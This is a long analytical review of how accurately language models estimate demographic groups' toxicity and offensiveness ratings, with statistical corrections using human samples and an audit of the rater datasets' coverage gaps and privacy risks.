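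Models tend to describe a group's spread of opinion more accurately than they simulate it. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found this in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, and *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same for most general-purpose models across nine tasks. Models built to imitate human behaviour tended to be better at simulating the spread than describing it. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when the researchers sampled individual answers from it and last when they asked it to state the distribution.

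A model that estimates a group's answers well may not answer like a member of that group. On a large fraction of questions in *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the most likely answer in a model's stated distribution differed from the answer with the highest probability when the model answered for itself.

Asking about a group also helps some models more than others. In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) prompted three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters to adopt an identity and either judge a comment or predict another group's judgment of it. Predicting improved Llama 3.1's agreement with the other group on most attributes but hardly changed the answers of Nemo, a model from Mistral and NVIDIA. Both prompts asked for a single label, so an answer could not show disagreement within a group.

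### Bias, shared error and noise

Amin and colleagues compare people and models as estimators of the same number, the share of a group that would call a comment toxic. If a developer averages k estimates, the expected squared error is:

squared error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the bias, the average error of such estimates for this comment and group. V is the variance of single estimates around their own average, and γ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The last two terms are the variance of the average, to which each estimate contributes V/k² and each pair contributes 2γV/k², for a total of γV + (1 − γ)V/k. Adding more estimates shrinks only the last term. If people with similar friends and news sources make similar mistakes, averaging their guesses can't remove the error they share.

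These invented figures are for a comment that 80% of women find toxic:

| Source | Bias (μ²) | Shared error (γV) | Reducible part, k = 1 | Total, k = 1 | Total, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People guessing the women's share | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.103 | 0.076 |
| A model estimating it | 0.040 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| Women giving their own answers | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.016 |

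One model estimate is much more accurate here than one woman's answer, but less accurate than a panel of ten women. Running the model ten times improves the estimate very little because its answers barely vary. Amin and colleagues found the same with real models. Combining models from different companies helped a little more, though a mixture was often less accurate than the best model in it.

Bias is therefore the main problem for models, and some of it appears to come from the training that makes them follow instructions. The version of Gemma 3 12B without that training had an average bias of about 1 percentage point for women and a variance of 0.033. The instruction-tuned version had a bias of about 10 points but a variance of 0.001, and its total error was lower. Because the bias figures are averages, overestimates on some comments can cancel underestimates on others, so a low figure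 doesn't mean each estimate is close.

Asking a model to reason first could make its estimates worse. Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find the comment "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic, reasoning that they were not the comment's target. The actual figure was 89%. Amin and colleagues found that reasoning models often shifted from predicting people's answers to applying a definition of toxicity themselves. This shift helped some models whose initial estimates were too high.

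### What three to five labels are worth

The human answers for women and men come from *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The study used 120 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, half likely to hurt women and half likely to hurt men, drawn equally from the low, middle and high thirds of predicted toxicity. The direct raters, 274 women and 272 men, each judged 24 comments, giving about 55 ratings per comment from each gender. Another 258 people guessed what percentage of women or men would call a comment toxic.

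Amin and colleagues added non-binary raters but could find far fewer of them, so each comment has only about 15 direct ratings from this group. They repeatedly drew small panels from the direct ratings and compared the panels' errors with the models' errors. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as three to five direct ratings.

Matching the accuracy of a panel of three to five people is a modest standard. If 80% of women find a comment toxic, the average of three women's answers typically misses that figure by 23 percentage points, and the average of five by 18. A model as accurate as these panels is still typically wrong by about 20 points. Such a model also saves little money when the group is easy to recruit. Duan and colleagues paid $1.20 for 24 judgments, or 5 cents each, so three to five labels cost 15 to 25 cents per comment before fees.

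The comparison slightly favours the human panels, because the researchers drew them from the same raters whose answers defined the correct share. With 55 raters, the sampling error in that share adds only about 0.003 to a model's squared error.

The result also depends on which model a developer picks, because models differed enough in bias that some beat people's guesses and others did not. Those guesses are a weak baseline. Duan and colleagues found that when guesses and direct answers cost the same, direct answers were more accurate at every budget they tried.

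### Smaller groups and noisier references

Amin and colleagues expected models to do worse on rare or narrowly defined groups because the training data contains less about those groups. In their test on DICES-350, all 16 models had larger errors for college-educated women than for college-educated people overall, and even larger errors for college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for Black raters than for White raters, and for older raters than for younger ones.

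Narrower groups also contain fewer raters, so their recorded shares have more sampling error. If single answers have an average variance of 0.16 and the group shrinks from 60 raters to 15, even a perfect model's measured squared error rises from 0.003 to 0.011. A model with a true squared error of 0.04 would appear almost a fifth worse from this effect alone.

The researchers score each model against the raw share without correcting for this, although the correction described earlier would have been easy to apply. They attribute the increase to bias, but an error in the recorded share can look like bias because it stays the same however often the model runs. The 16 models are also not independent evidence, since they were all scored against answers from the same few women.

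Sampling error probably isn't the whole explanation. DICES-350 has nearly as many Black raters as White ones, so group size can't account for the gap between them, though another set of raters might have produced a different gap. When the researchers narrowed Generation Z to men, and then to men with no more than a high-school education, several models' errors fell even though each group was smaller than the last.

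The same problem affects the non-binary raters in the toxicity data. Models had slightly larger errors for them than for women or men, which Amin and colleagues attribute to sparse training data. But with about 15 raters per comment instead of 55, noise in the reference would add roughly 0.008 to the squared error, which may be enough to explain the difference.

### Telling two groups apart

Amin and colleagues also tested estimates of the difference between groups, because estimates can be good for each group and still get the difference wrong. For each comment, they subtracted the estimate for one group from the estimate for another, then correlated these differences with the real ones.

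For men and non-binary people, human guesses about the guessers' own groups correlated at 0.31 with the real differences. The correlation was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B, 0.07 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning, and 0.08 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort. Only GPT-5.1 at low or moderate effort did about as well as people. Noise in the non-binary reference data lowers the correlation for both people and models, so it can't explain why people did better. But the human result rests on few non-binary participants. They gave an average of 3.5 guesses per comment, which implies about 18 participants if each judged 24 comments. The p-values were also between 0.02 and 0.03, with 19 models in the comparison.

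When the groups were women and men, the best models did as well as people. GPT-5.1 with moderate reasoning reached 0.34, compared with 0.27 for people guessing about their own gender and 0.35 for people guessing about the other gender.

Neither people nor models could predict the differences between women and non-binary people. The paper concludes that the two groups largely agree, because the recorded differences have a spread of only 0.032. That figure is more likely a variance than a standard deviation, because a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points would be far less than the 10 or so points that sampling error alone should produce. A variance of 0.032 would make the standard deviation 18 points, so the two groups may disagree more than the paper suggests.

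### Correcting a model with a few human ratings

Mehrotra and colleagues start from the assumption that the model is biased. They wanted each group's average over 1,000 POPQUORN ratings, and allowed themselves to look at only 200 of the human answers. Their method extends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human sample to measure the model's error and then subtracts it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula:

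estimate = λ × (model's average on items without human ratings) + average of (human rating − λ × model's rating) on items with them

Suppose a model labels 50% of the comments that people haven't rated as offensive. On a random sample that people have rated, the model labels 49% as offensive and people label 30%. If λ, which controls how much weight the model gets, is 1, the corrected estimate is 50 − 19 = 31%. If the model's bias grew by 20 points, both of the model's averages would rise by 20 points and the estimate would stay the same. The correction therefore works on average however biased the model is, provided that the human sample is random. A developer can lower λ when the model is uninformative.

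According to *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), the uncertainty from the human sample depends on how much the gap between human and model ratings varies. If the model's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with individual people's, the best choice of λ makes 200 human ratings out of 1,000 as precise as about 250. A model that can't predict individuals' ratings well adds little precision.

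Mehrotra and colleagues measured success partly by interval coverage, how often a confidence interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should do so in about 95% of repeated trials. These are GPT-5.2's results on offensiveness, averaged over three age groups and 20 trials:

| Method | Interval coverage | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 12% | 20.1 points |
| GPT-5.2, answering as the rater's demographic profile | 13% | 19.7 points |
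| GPT-5.2, with ten example ratings | 53% | 14.2 points |
| Corrected, human ratings sampled uniformly | 95% | 3.9 points |
| Corrected, more human ratings from difficult groups | 95% | 6.0 points |

The uncorrected intervals failed because they accounted for random variation but not bias. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give the example of a question that 40% of people answer correctly and a model gets right 60% of the time. With about 24 simulated answers, a typical 95% interval no longer reaches 40%, and with 1,000 it runs from 57% to 63%. They propose using questions with known human answers to find how many simulated answers a developer can use before the intervals start to miss the human result. For yes-or-no questions, they interpret that number as how many people the model is worth.

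GPT-5.2's politeness estimates needed less correction. Its uncorrected intervals had an average coverage of 88% to 93%, and its average errors were 7.0 to 7.5 points, close to the 6.4 points after uniform correction. Correction matters most when the bias is large compared with the error of the human sample.

The paper doesn't report how accurate the 200 human ratings would have been without a model. A rough calculation suggests that they would have been nearly as accurate as the corrected model estimates, and that most of the accuracy after correction came from them. About 32% of the ratings in the offensiveness sample counted as offensive, so with the same number of labels per age group, human ratings alone would have missed by about 4.8 points on average, compared with 3.9 after uniform correction.

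The 95% coverage also applies only to the group's average among the 1,000 recorded ratings, which each trial treated as the true value, and not to the average among all Americans of that age. Since so few people may have supplied the ratings for those aged 50 or over, an interval that covers their average could easily miss the view of older people in general.

### Sampling more from difficult groups

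Uniform sampling yielded only about 22 ratings from people aged 50 or over, the group that GPT-5.2 matched worst. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore adapted an idea from *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), which is to collect more human labels where the model seems less reliable. They sampled some ratings uniformly, used them to predict the model's squared error from a rater's demographics, and sampled the rest in proportion to the predicted error.

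Unequal sampling distorts a simple average, so the researchers used inverse probability weighting, in which each rating counts for 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a dataset has 100 ratings from older people, 40 from men who average 3 and 60 from women who average 2. The true average is 2.4. A developer collects half of the men's ratings and a tenth of the women's:

| | Ratings collected | Average | Weight of each | Total weight |
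|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20 | 3 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 40 |
| Women | 6 | 2 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 60 |

The unweighted average is 2.77 because men are overrepresented, while the weighted average is (40 × 3 + 60 × 2) / 100 = 2.4. Weighting can't correct for the absence of people who had no chance of selection, since their weight would be 1 divided by 0. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that a related correction requires every selection probability to be known and safely above zero.

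Weights also have a cost. If one woman in the example had answered a point higher, the estimate would have risen by 0.1, five times as much as for one man. In the offensiveness results, the cost exceeded the benefit:

| Age | Ratings, uniform | Ratings, targeted | Error, uniform | Error, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 87 | 85 | 2.4 points | 7.3 points |
| 35–49 | 91 | 89 | 3.6 points | 5.6 points |
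| 50 or over | 22 | 26 | 5.6 points | 5.2 points |

The youngest group lost only two ratings, but its error tripled, probably because the selection probabilities depended on other attributes as well as age, which made the weights within the group unequal. The oldest group's gain of 0.4 points could be chance, with only 20 trials. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help difficult groups, not to improve the average, but on this task it may not have helped even those groups. On politeness, the error for the oldest group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 points, while the average over all ages rose from 6.4 to 7.1.

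The sampling rule itself may be part of the problem. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give the variance of a corrected average over n ratings:

variance = (1/n) × [variance of human ratings + average of (human − model)² × (1/π − 1)]

Here π is the chance of collecting a particular rating. The best rule makes π proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues used the squared error itself. Suppose half of the ratings have an expected squared error of 4 and half of 1, and the developer can collect 20% of them. The part of the formula that depends on the rule is the average of squared error divided by π:

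| Rule | Chance for each half | Average of squared error / π |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% and 20% | 12.5 |
| Square root of squared error | 27% and 13% | 11.25 |
| Squared error | 32% and 8% | 12.5 |

Sampling in proportion to squared error gives the same variance as uniform sampling, even when the developer predicts every error correctly. Mehrotra and colleagues had to learn the errors from at most 200 ratings, and inaccurate predictions usually increase the variance. The equality is only approximate for their estimator, which is slightly different. Li and colleagues recommend a compromise between uniform and targeted sampling that, in large samples, is at least as precise as either.

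### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

The two teams gave models different tasks and held them to different standards.

| | *From Fallback to Frontline* | Mehrotra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A group's share on each comment | A group's average over all the comments |
| Prompt | Estimate a percentage of the group | Give one rating from 1 to 5, with or without a demographic profile |
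| Human ratings | 1 to 10 per comment | 200 in total |
| Test | Squared error | Interval coverage and average error |

How a model compares with a small panel depends mostly on whether the target is the rating of a single comment or the average over many. Suppose a model's estimates are typically 20 points off on single comments and 10 points too high on average. On any one comment, the model is about as accurate as a panel of four women. But if 120 women each rated a different one of the 120 comments, their overall average would typically be off by only about 4 points. People's individual errors mostly cancel over many comments, while the model's 10-point bias remains, so the model would pass the first team's test but fail the second's.

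The prompt can add to the bias. If 30% of people find each of 100 comments offensive, a model that gives the most common answer will label none of them offensive, while a model that correctly estimates percentages will give 30% for each. Some of GPT-5.2's error may come from this difference in format, although it also failed when told, in the same format, to answer as a person with the rater's demographics.

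A developer could combine the two methods by asking the model for a group percentage and correcting it with human ratings, though neither team tried this. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) offers some support for the idea. It found that keeping a model's full set of probabilities, instead of only its top answer, can affect the precision of the corrected results. Duan and colleagues tested a similar approach using outsiders' guesses instead of a model's. Combining many guesses with one to three labels per comment from the target group gave the most accurate estimates when the budget was small and a label from the group cost five or ten times as much as a guess. With a large budget, asking the group directly was usually best.

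## Groups that the datasets leave out

Researchers can test a simulated rater only against people whose ratings someone has collected. Neither DICES nor POPQUORN has raters living in Nigeria, texts in Spanish or any record of who is Muslim. Statistical methods can't fill these gaps, because researchers can't calculate an estimate or a margin of error for a group with no identified raters.

Group coverage means which groups a dataset contains at all. It can have several kinds of gap:

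| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | All of POPQUORN's raters come from the US |
| Language | D3CODE covers 21 countries, but only in English |
| Attribute | DICES doesn't record religion |
| Category within an attribute | The final DICES-350 pool contains only women and men |
| Intersection | POPQUORN's offensiveness task has one Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree |

Some groups are in the published data but disappear before anyone tests a model.

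### Hispanic and non-binary raters in POPQUORN

For the POPQUORN dataset, Pei and Jurgens collected ratings from Hispanic and non-binary people and estimated how those ratings differed from other raters'. Two later studies used the dataset to test simulated raters but dropped both groups.

| Analysis | Genders | Races | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and Jurgens | Men, women, non-binary people | Asian, Black, Hispanic or Latino, White | Omits 16 of the 262 offensiveness raters because their categories were too rare |
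| Sun and colleagues | Men, women | Asian, Black, White | No combinations of attributes |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | Men, women | Asian, Black, White | Ages 18 to 69, at least a high-school education, no more than two attributes at once |

Both teams said that the missing groups had too few ratings. For offensiveness, this is a good reason, because the original regression implies that there were only about six Hispanic raters. The standard error was 0.078 for Hispanic raters, compared with 0.045 for the roughly 34 Black raters, and the estimate of six allows for the error in the Asian comparison group.

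Almost a fifth of Americans are Hispanic, so six Hispanic raters out of 262 is far too few for a sample meant to match the country. Prolific balanced its samples using categories based on census questions, and the US census has asked about Hispanic origin separately from race, so the quotas may not have covered Hispanic origin. Some Hispanic raters may also have described themselves as White.

The reason is weaker for politeness, where the standard error for Hispanic raters (0.036) was only slightly larger than for Black raters (0.032). The politeness task probably had enough Hispanic raters for a comparison at least as good as the one for Black raters in the offensiveness task.

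Because of these omissions, the finding that models match White raters best shows only that they match White raters better than the two other racial groups tested. Hispanic and non-binary raters tended to give lower offensiveness scores than other raters, so models that overrate offensiveness could match them worse than they match the groups tested.

Omissions can also mislead later readers. Sun and colleagues write in their paper's ethics section that POPQUORN contains no gender identities other than men and women, although they correctly say in the limitations section that the dataset has too few ratings from people with other gender identities.

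Narrow groups are also left out, because they have too few ratings. The attributes that Occhipinti and colleagues kept allow 144 combinations of gender, age, race and education, but their offensiveness data has only 251 raters and about eight ratings per comment. An average combination would have a rating on only about 6% of comments, so they combined no more than two attributes at a time.

Combining datasets removes more information. Orlikowski and colleagues kept only the four attributes that all five of their source datasets shared, and they call this a major limitation. One of those sources, a set of tweets rated for sentiment, also records income, employment, living situation and politics, according to Kamruzzaman and colleagues. But its raters were all over 50, so it can't be used to study younger people's views.

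### What the main datasets record

Three other datasets cover some of what DICES and POPQUORN miss. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had Americans rate the toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and asked them about their religion, politics, parenthood and LGBTQ+ status. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected offensiveness ratings in 21 countries. *Whose View of Safety?* presents DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images rated by people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity.

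| Dataset | Recruited from | Raters | Items | Ratings per item | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | US | 123 | 350 | 123 | Gender, age, race, education |
| DICES-990 | India and US | 173 | 990 | 60–70 | Gender, age, race, education, country |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | US, through Prolific | 262 | 1,500 | 8.7 | Gender, age, race, education, occupation |
| POPQUORN, politeness | US, through Prolific | 506 | 3,718 | 6.7 | Gender, age, race, education, occupation |
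| Kumar and colleagues | US, through Mechanical Turk | 17,280 | 107,620 | 5 | Gender, age, race, education, LGBTQ+ status, importance of religion, politics, parenthood |
| D3CODE | 21 countries | 4,309 | 4,554 | At least 24 | Country, gender, age, perceived social status, moral values |
| DIVE | Prolific | 637 | 1,000 | About 32 | Gender, age, ethnicity |

All the items are in English. None of the datasets lists disability or caste among its attributes, so none can show whether a simulated rater matches disabled people or Dalits.

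DIVE has the best coverage of intersections between demographic groups. Its creators recruited 23 to 25 people for each combination of ethnicity, gender and age, such as Latinx men aged 44 or over, and excluded those who failed attention checks. The paper's larger total of 35,164 ratings probably includes ratings from the excluded people. But each rater judged only about 50 images, so a typical image has only about one rating from each combination, such as one from a young Black woman.

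An analysis by race alone would have missed differences between Black raters of different ages. The paper divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, but 1.39 for those aged 18 to 27, 1.30 for those aged 28 to 43 and 1.06 for those aged 44 or over. DIVE's age groups may still hide differences, because the oldest combines people of 45 with people of 80.

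### Religion, parenthood and LGBTQ+ status

The attributes that DICES and POPQUORN leave out may matter more than the ones they record. Kumar and colleagues estimated how much each trait changes the odds that a person calls a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The last column below shows what their odds ratios would mean if 30% of the comparison group's answers were "toxic".

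| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share answering "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parents | Non-parents | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Women | Men | 0.95* | 29% |

\* Not statistically significant.

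The model treats each person's ratings as one result and allows for extra variation between people, so its margins of error should be more reliable than POPQUORN's.

The small effect of race may be misleading because the analysis puts all minorities in one category. If Black raters were stricter than White raters and Hispanic raters more lenient, as in POPQUORN, the two differences would partly cancel out. Similarly, raters reported how important religion was to them but not which religion they followed, so devout Muslims and devout Christians count as one group.

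Some of these attributes may also help simulated raters. When Kamruzzaman and colleagues tried every combination of eight attributes on these ratings, four of their five models did better with some combination than with none. The best combination for each of the four included LGBTQ+ status or the importance of religion. As with the study's other best combinations, some of this may be luck, but nobody could use DICES or POPQUORN to check.

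Despite the large number of raters, many comments would have none from smaller groups. About 16% of raters are LGBTQ+, so with five raters per comment, roughly 42% of comments would have no LGBTQ+ rater (0.84⁵). Non-binary people are 1% of raters, so about 95% of comments would have no non-binary rater.

Kumar and colleagues chose to collect five ratings per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each comment. For 78% of the comments, the average of five ratings was close to the average of all ten. This test is easy to pass because the ten ratings include the five. It also covers only the overall average, so it doesn't show how many ratings a researcher would need to learn what LGBTQ+ people think of a comment.

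### American arguments, rated in 21 countries

Davani and colleagues recruited at least 500 people in each of eight regions. They wanted at least 15% of each region's raters to be 50 or older, but reached only 13% in Latin America and 10% in Sub-Saharan Africa. All the raters from Sub-Saharan Africa lived in Ghana or Nigeria. The researchers warn against treating a few countries as representative of a whole region, or a country as a single culture. Australia's raters, for example, may not represent Aboriginal Australians well.

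The researchers also left out some attributes to protect raters or to keep countries comparable. They set no quota for non-binary people because disclosing that identity is unsafe in many countries, and only 41 of the 4,309 raters are listed as neither men nor women. They didn't ask about sexual orientation, and they didn't analyze caste because it matters only in some regions.

The comments fit some regions much better than others. They come from existing English-language datasets, and one comment tells "trumpers" to defend a Christian child predator. A Nigerian rater's judgment of an argument between Americans may reveal little about how that rater would judge an insult common in Lagos. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that English data probably contains less offensive content about the politics and social groups of some regions.

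Oddly, raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe were the most likely to say that they didn't understand a comment. They did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China and Japan. It seems more likely that raters in other regions were less willing to admit confusion and guessed instead than that they understood the comments better. The attention check would not have caught this guessing, because it consisted of five harmless comments that raters had to mark as not offensive at all.

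D3CODE also doesn't record whether raters belong to some of the groups that its comments discuss. Davani and colleagues chose 40% of the comments because they mention groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and regions disagreed most about these comments. But the dataset doesn't record raters' sexual orientation, and the paper doesn't list religion among the raters' attributes. A developer can compare how Brazilians and Germans judge a comment about gay people, but not how gay and straight raters judge it.

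The toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues record which raters are LGBTQ+, but the researchers selected comments by their predicted toxicity, not by the group each comment mentions.

### The Ghost Annotator

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) used D3CODE to compare two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to the ten largest groups defined by gender, age and region. It reports that the models resembled men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa least and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania most. It suggests that training text contains too few African perspectives.

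Their method has five steps:

1. For each human rating, score the mismatch between the rater's answer and the model's probabilities.
2. Summarize each rater by three numbers, the quartiles of their mismatch scores. A quarter of the scores lie below the lowest quartile, half below the middle one and three-quarters below the highest.
3. Summarize the model in the same way, but use only items on which its answer matched no human answer. This summary is the "ghost annotator".
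4. Compare the model's three numbers with each rater's using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions.
5. Find the quarter of raters who are nearest to the model, and calculate what share of each group belongs to it. Without any group differences, each share would be about 25%.

The mismatch score is:

mismatch = [(1 − p)² + sum of the squares of the other probabilities] / number of answers

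Here p is the probability that the model gave to the rater's answer. Suppose that, for one comment, a model gives probability 1 to a rating of 3 on D3CODE's scale from 0 to 4. The mismatch is 0 if the rater also chose 3, and (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4 for every other answer. A rater who chose 4 therefore gets the same score as one who chose 0, although the first was slightly stricter than the model's prediction and the second was far more lenient.

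Using quartiles loses still more information, because they don't show which comments caused the mismatch. The cosine similarity between sets of quartiles also doesn't depend on their overall size, so raters with quartiles of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 count as identical to raters with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, whose mismatch with the model is twice as large.

A rater near the ghost may not resemble the model. The ghost's numbers come from items on which the model's answer differed from everyone's, so a rater near it could be someone whose answers often differ from the model's. Lai and colleagues write at one point that the ghost can be used to identify the human moderators whom a model least resembles, but in their group comparison they treat the nearest raters as the most similar.

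The main result could also be chance. In the comparisons behind it, between 21.3% and 21.8% of the young men from Sub-Saharan Africa were among the nearest raters. With 169 men in the group, the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points, so these shares are about one standard error below 25%. The lowest of ten groups would typically be about 1.5 standard errors below 25% by chance alone.

Lai and colleagues emphasize that the result was almost the same for all four models when they built the ghosts from three other datasets. These 12 comparisons all appear to use the same pool of D3CODE raters, with each person counted four times. (A share of 21.45% matches 145 out of 676, which is 4 × 169, but doesn't match any whole number of people out of 169.) Each person probably appears once for every model, so the 12 results are close to one result repeated.

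When the researchers built the ghosts from D3CODE itself, the pattern changed. The share for young men from Sub-Saharan Africa was 13% with Llama 3.2 1B, the lowest of the ten groups, and 27% with Llama 3.1 8B, the second highest. The 13% is too low to be sampling error alone, so the group's mismatch scores for the 1B model probably differ from other people's. The method can't show whether that model matches the group better or worse than it matches other people.

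Researchers could run a simpler test by comparing a model's ratings with each region's average on the same comments. D3CODE has at least three ratings per comment from each region, which would be enough to compare regions over thousands of comments.

### People who don't join rating platforms

A quota can give a sample the right number of older people or Nigerians, but it doesn't make them typical of their group. In an invented example, half of all people over 60 are often online and half rarely are. Among those often online, 40% find a comment offensive, compared with 60% of the others, so the figure for the whole group is 50%. A platform that reaches only those who are often online would get about 40%, however many people it recruited.

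We know little about the size of this effect for offensiveness ratings, but the recruitment rules suggest it could be large. D3CODE includes only people who said they read and wrote English very well. Davani and colleagues note that their data reflects which parts of each society do this kind of work.

Kumar and colleagues required raters to have had at least 95% of their past work approved on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. This rule may keep out careless people, but it could also keep out people who had honest answers rejected by earlier employers. More than half of the raters were under 35, and only 3% were 65 or older.

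Platforms also influence which categories a dataset can include. DIVE includes only two genders because Prolific couldn't be expected to have enough people of other genders to fill every combination of age and ethnicity.

A developer could check for platform effects by recruiting some people another way, such as by post or through a disability organization, and having them rate the same items. If their answers differed from those of platform workers in the same demographic group, matching the platform workers' answers would be a poor test of whether a simulated rater matches the group.

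### Details that could identify a rater

Recording more about raters improves coverage but makes individuals easier to identify. In the analysis by Kumar and colleagues, the eight attributes in the table above have 5,184 possible combinations, so there are about three raters for each on average. Raters aren't spread evenly across them, so many probably have a combination that no other rater shares.

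When a rater's combination of traits is unique in a dataset, the privacy risk comes from people who already know that the rater took part. A colleague who also knew the rater's age, education, politics and family situation might find the right row, and then learn whether the rater was LGBTQ+ and what they thought of each comment. The combination alone doesn't reveal a name, because many people outside the dataset may share it.

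Small categories increase the risk. In D3CODE's published table, only one rater from India or Singapore isn't listed as a man or a woman.

Researchers can protect raters by letting them decline demographic questions. Pei and Jurgens did this, and so did Kumar and colleagues. About 3% of Kumar and colleagues' raters didn't say whether they were LGBTQ+, so their answers can't count toward any test of that group. The people with the most to lose from exposure may be the most likely to decline. Merging small categories also protects raters, but it removes the small groups that better coverage was supposed to add.

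The dataset's owner could also keep the detailed attributes private and test models for developers. Developers would submit a model's ratings and receive only a score for each group above a minimum size. They could learn how well the model matched LGBTQ+ raters without seeing who those raters were. Groups below the minimum would still be left out.
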